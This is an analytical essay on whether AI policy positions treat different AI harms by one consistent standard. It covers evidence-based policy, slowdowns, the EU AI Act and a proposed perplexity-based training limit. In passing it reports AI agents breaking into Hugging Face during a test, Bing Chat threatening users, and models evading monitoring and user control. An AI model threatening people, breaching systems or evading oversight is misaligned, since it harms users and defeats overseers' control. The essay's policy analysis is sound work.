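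The California report chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so its cases can't show how often early action helps. It also acknowledges that these cases differ from AI in important ways. People can't opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole the way they can choose not to smoke. A government can enforce a building code within its own borders, but software crosses borders easily. And AI is developing much faster than cars did, so a debate as long as the one over seat belts would leave little time to act.

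Past cases are least informative about extinction. If a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be alive to study it, so the historical record would contain no human extinctions however large the risks had been. The histories of tobacco, asbestos and nuclear accidents are a good guide to harms that society can survive, including most job losses and cyberattacks, but they can't show that trial and error is safe when recovery is impossible.

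People have occasionally had to assess a risk of extinction without being able to learn by trial and error. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to sustain itself, and went ahead with the test. They could rely on the calculation because they understood the physics well. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that AI has no comparable theory.

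## Do the main positions on AI policy apply one standard?

Four positions dominate the debate about AI. Some people want evidence before governments act on any harm, while others want to slow AI down because of all its harms. A third group recommends taking precautions against catastrophes but waiting to see how AI affects jobs. A fourth wants governments to deal with present harms before predicted ones. We can test each position by asking which features of the harms justify treating them alike or differently.

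### Evidence before action

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that in 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before pursuing "highly committal" policies. This is a single standard because the evidence needed depends on how much a policy commits a government to, whichever harm the policy addresses. It also allows light measures on weak evidence, and Bommasani's group calls for incident reporting and monitoring.

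But the standard covers only government commitments. Someone who wants strong evidence before an irreversible law should also want it before an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction, and they prefer resilience. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend measures, such as better defences for software, that would limit the damage from many kinds of harm. They oppose restricting access to AI to prevent misuse, partly because society would then depend on a few companies. They can treat job losses and catastrophes alike because they expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time to notice a harm and respond.

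That expectation is more plausible for harms that depend on employers reorganising their work than for harms that a single attacker or agent can cause. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any business had adopted the main model behind the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor apply one standard, but it relies on an assumption about speed that may hold for only some AI harms.

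Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, wants governments to keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. This is a fair way to compare harms because it applies equally to a biased hiring tool and a model that could help build a weapon. But a government that can't require information until it knows the marginal risk may never learn it.

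### Does a demand for evidence favour some harms?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that demanding the same evidence for every harm still treats harms unequally, because some are much easier to study.

Researchers can easily check whether a model openly insults a group of people, but it is harder to detect the subtler associations that remain after developers have trained the model not to insult anyone. Companies also choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause.

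Evidence is scarcest for harms that have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record was part of why engineers neglected safety warnings.

They add that technology companies fund or employ many of the researchers who produce the evidence. Five of the 17 people who signed the article calling for a high standard had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

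The objection about measurement supports action on some present harms as well as on catastrophes, since subtle discrimination is also hard to measure. It applies to the downsides of regulation too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), points out that nobody can count the innovations that a rule kept researchers from pursuing. Anyone who allows for missing evidence about harms should also allow for missing evidence about lost benefits.

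The remedy Casper and his colleagues propose distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to document their tests. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces evidence.

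They propose 15 such measures. Developers would register their most advanced models, let outsiders assess the risks, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. As of February 2025, by their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a national institute to study AI.

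One objection to reporting rules is that they would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that paperwork burdens them much less than a ban would, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. Another objection is that reporting rules could lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further. This is mostly convincing, although information can mislead. A company that looks hard for incidents will report more of them than a careless competitor, so legislators might punish the more careful company.

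Most of the 15 measures collect information from developers about their own systems. That information could reveal a dangerous capability but not a fall in hiring across an occupation, so a government that sought evidence about every harm would also need data from employers.

### Slowing AI down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption as risks, and concludes that companies must improve AI more slowly so that efforts to prevent these risks can keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is asking for limits on his own company. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a stop or pause in development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

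The engineer Philippe Fauchet also supports limits, provided they become global. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) considers the threat to jobs the most pressing danger for most families, and cites a survey in which 71 per cent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

AI may advance faster than people can respond to any of these harms. Slower progress would leave more time to detect each harm and act before it became irreversible, so one standard can support a slowdown for several reasons at once. But governments can also prepare benefits and training before job losses happen, so they can respond faster. Nobody yet knows how to prepare nearly as well for a loss of control, so it is a stronger reason to slow down.

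A slowdown might not protect jobs in the short run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could slow its progress by using its computing power differently. In the paper's example, the share used for research on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. People could continue to use existing models, and society could keep learning from that use. But employers could also keep replacing staff, perhaps faster if the extra capacity made AI cheaper. Workers would benefit mainly from the delay to more capable models.

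Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about who should control it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit could protect the leading company from its competitors, which is a reason to let someone other than the companies set the pace.

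### Precautions for security and observation for jobs

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AI safety rejects waiting for conclusive evidence of harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because people can't safely observe such a harm first and fix it afterwards. Since this argument rests on irreversibility, it would apply equally to a severe, permanent economic harm.

Sarma and colleagues extend the split to jobs. They think capabilities should guide security policy, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Labour policy can respond to observed effects, such as lost jobs and lower wages. But governments have to prepare in advance, because it takes years to set up retraining places and benefits that workers can take from one job to the next, and to make room in the budget.

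Their justification for treating security differently is that being unprepared for a dangerous capability would cost much more than building the means to test for it too early. The same reasoning can support different policies on jobs. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will advance fast enough to cause serious harm soon. Early action wastes money if AI advances slowly and avoids a loss if it advances fast. With invented figures:

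| Measure | Waste if AI is slow | Loss avoided if AI is fast | Act early if the chance of fast progress is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Building the capacity to support displaced workers | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Retraining millions of workers now | 10 | 15 | 40% |

If the chance of harm is 30 per cent, the government should test models and build capacity, but wait before retraining millions of people. In doing so, it would be applying the same rule to all three measures.

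But an adviser would be inconsistent if they assumed fast progress when discussing security and slow progress when discussing jobs. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI will arrive soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes it will take longer. They ask decision-makers to be explicit about these assumptions.

The adviser could reply that AI will affect jobs later than it acquires dangerous capabilities. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. That 69-year gap only weakly supports waiting, because changes in wording alone can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years, and progress since the survey has been faster than most people forecast. Young people could also struggle to find work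 long before AI did every job.

### Present harms before predicted ones

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, who had together written an influential critique of language models, replied that the letter distracted from harms already happening, such as worker exploitation and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce.

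Certainty is a better reason to prioritise a present harm than the fact that it is happening now. If timing alone justified priority, governments would have been right to ignore asbestos dust until workers fell ill. A present harm needs no discount for the chance that it will never happen, so a certain loss of 100 deserves more attention than a 1 per cent chance of losing 5,000. The same loss deserves less attention than a 1 per cent chance of losing 50,000, so the size of the predicted harm still matters.

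Some present harms are also hard to see. A reader of the newsletter AI Frontiers gives the examples of a résumé that an algorithm ranks 47th instead of 12th and a loan that costs 0.4 per cent more. Nobody sues over either, but millions of such decisions could do a lot of damage, and later models might learn from the results. This is a good argument for acting on present harms before people complain, and it does not require dismissing predicted ones.

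Reducing present harms and preventing predicted ones compete for money and political attention, but less than one would expect from the argument between their supporters. Disclosure and incident reporting, for example, can reveal both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. People who want to deal with present harms first apply one standard if they give predicted harms less weight because those harms are uncertain, but not if they ignore predicted harms until the present ones are solved.

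### One decision, several harms

All four positions face a practical problem. A government can adopt a different policy for each harm only if it can act on each one separately, but some decisions affect all the harms at once. When a company releases a model, for example, that model may displace translators, make biased decisions, help hackers and evade its users' control.

These decisions are shared levers. Other measures are separate levers, because they mostly affect one harm.

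| Lever | Harms it affects | Room for treating harms differently |
|---|---|---|
| Training a more capable model | All | Little, although developers can remove some dangerous material from the training data |
| Offering a model on a company's servers | All | Some, through filters, identity checks and bans |
| Publishing a model's weights | All | Very little, because users can remove many safeguards |
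| Unemployment benefits and retraining | Labour disruption | Full |
| Rules for hiring and lending | Unfair decisions | Full |
| Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Biological misuse | Full |

Separate policy tools make it easier to combine waiting with precaution. A government can allow a company to release a model, monitor the model's effects on employment, and require filters for questions about weapons. Access limits, such as Anthropic's on Claude Mythos Preview, can also combine the two.

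The distinction is not always sharp. A filter is a separate tool only while the developer controls the model. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that their categories of policy are "not cleanly separable", because one new capability can both raise security concerns and change investment plans.

### Should the least reversible harm decide?

When a decision affects every harm, one possible rule is to base it on the least reversible harm. If releasing a model could cause a permanent disaster, the government would hold the model back, even if waiting to take precautions was the right policy for every other harm.

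An example shows where this rule works. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 if its developer offered it on the developer's own servers, and 12 if the developer published the weights. Job losses would cause damage of 1 after compensation. The expected damage from biological misuse is 12. Filters would cost 1 and reduce that damage to 2, but they work only on the developer's servers.

| Decision | Value |
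|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 0 |
| Offer it without filters | 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 |
| Offer it with filters | 10 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 6 |
| Publish the weights | 12 − 1 − 12 = −1 |

The risk of biological misuse should rule out publishing the model here, but not releasing it with filters. If the filters didn't exist, the risk would justify withholding the model altogether. If the expected damage from misuse were only 2, publication would be the best choice, worth 9, even though nobody could reverse it.

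The least reversible harm should therefore determine the policy only when separate measures can't reduce it enough and the remaining risk outweighs what people would lose by holding back. Permanence alone isn't enough reason to hold back because, as Sunstein points out, both holding back and going ahead can cause irreversible losses. If a loss allows no recovery, even a small remaining risk can outweigh the benefits.

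People learn how a model would affect jobs mainly by using it, so holding it back also stops that learning. Governments can reduce this loss by restricting only some activities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power companies use to improve AI, while leaving them free to do safety research and serve customers. They value outside access partly because it spreads information about what models can do.

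Companies would have a reason to relabel their research, so Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Dean and Larsen argue that a simple audit would not be robust enough, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

### Triggers for changing course

A government that waits on one harm can decide in advance what would make it reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who assumes advanced AI is far away should reconsider if AI completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research.

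They would use these triggers to prompt a reassessment, and warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached other impressive milestones without a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to choose meaningful thresholds in advance, and disagree about what each one means when AI reaches it.

The same record could support the opposite conclusion, because if governments did little after earlier milestones, a promise to reassess may achieve little after the next one. Whether a trigger should bring automatic action or only a reassessment depends on whether a false alarm or a delay would do more harm. American states already extend unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment is high enough, and a false alarm there leads only to some unnecessary payments. A mistaken automatic ban on a model could do much more harm,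 though an expiry date would limit it.

Triggers also have to allow for the time a response takes. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders early on limited information can work better than closing them later on full information. Suppose the length of project that AI can complete doubles every four months, and that legislators need a year to respond. If AI becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-day projects, legislators have to start responding when it can complete five-day projects, because that length will double three times before the response is ready. The evidence of danger may still look weak when they have to start.

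### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) propose "radical optionality", a strategy in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build up their ability to regulate later. Bullock (2026) places it between permissionless innovation, under which governments mostly enforce existing laws, and a strong precautionary principle, under which developers would have to prove that their systems were safe.

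As LawAI explains, some measures make AI meaningfully safer without significantly hindering innovation, and governments should adopt them aggressively. The Future of Life Institute's *How to govern AI when you can't predict the future* mentions transparency, reporting, evaluations, cybersecurity standards and hiring more technical experts. Many of these are process regulations, so people who disagree about substantive rules could still support them.

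The strategy applies the logic of quasi-option value to every harm, because governments give up a little now to have better choices later. If its supporters apply it evenly, they must also prepare for job losses with better hiring data and benefits that could expand quickly. But the strategy can't keep every option open, so it also needs some substantive rules for irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights.

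Governments that build institutional capacity to keep their options open also have to use it. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses building this capacity because advanced AI may arrive within a decade, but one commenter on AI Frontiers objects that the strategy assumes people will know when to act. Another worries that regulators who serve at the president's pleasure will find it harder to recruit experts. Clear triggers for action would help with the first problem, but political control of regulators could undermine the strategy even if everyone agreed on the evidence.

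### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, regulates both specific uses of AI and general-purpose models. It bans a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. Most other uses face light rules or none. Because developers of general-purpose models can't foresee every use, the Act also regulates the models themselves, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

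The high-risk list comes close to applying one standard to different facts. Before adding a use, the European Commission must consider how severe and likely the harm is, how many people it could affect, and how easily they could correct or reverse the outcome. A government following these criteria would treat a film recommendation differently from a decision about someone's benefits.

But the criteria don't specify how much evidence is enough. Kolt and colleagues find it unclear what information would lead the EU to add a use to the list or remove one. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. Still, the uncertainty makes the standard harder to check, since two officials could accept the same criteria and demand very different amounts of evidence.

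The Act also regulates AI that decides whom to hire, but not the loss of jobs to AI. That difference is defensible, because a product rule can make a hiring tool fairer but can't support people whose occupation is shrinking. Benefits and retraining are better suited to that. The difference would become a double standard only if governments treated the Act as a complete response to AI and did nothing about job losses through other policies.

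### Common limits on training

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a precaution that would apply to a factor common to several AI harms. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a lower score means better prediction.

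Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects new capabilities soon but doesn't know which ones, and expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable.

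The proposal passes the consistency test for loss of control because it ties the precaution to a relevant feature, observability, and states what would end the restriction. Developers could resume once monitoring had improved. But if that milestone proved unreachable, the limit would become permanent, and people would lose whatever benefits more capable models could have brought.

It is less clear whether perplexity is the right measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that companies divide text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 pieces and the other into 130, their average errors per piece are 1 and 0.77, so the second model looks better. Measuring error per character would solve this.

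The objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) are harder to answer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the proposal and has published his company's figures. But he points out that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards.

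凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article on the reply, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. The article adds that developers could make their scores look worse without weakening their models, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. If he is right, a badly designed limit could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

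Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, so the two are compatible. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who says perplexity may still be better than a limit on computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

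A voluntary limit also rewards any company that ignores it, as Fauchet argues. Companies would also be tempted to declare that their own monitors had reached the milestone. Amodei's legislative proposals include independent testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators could check whether a model had reached the limit and whether monitoring was good enough to go beyond it.
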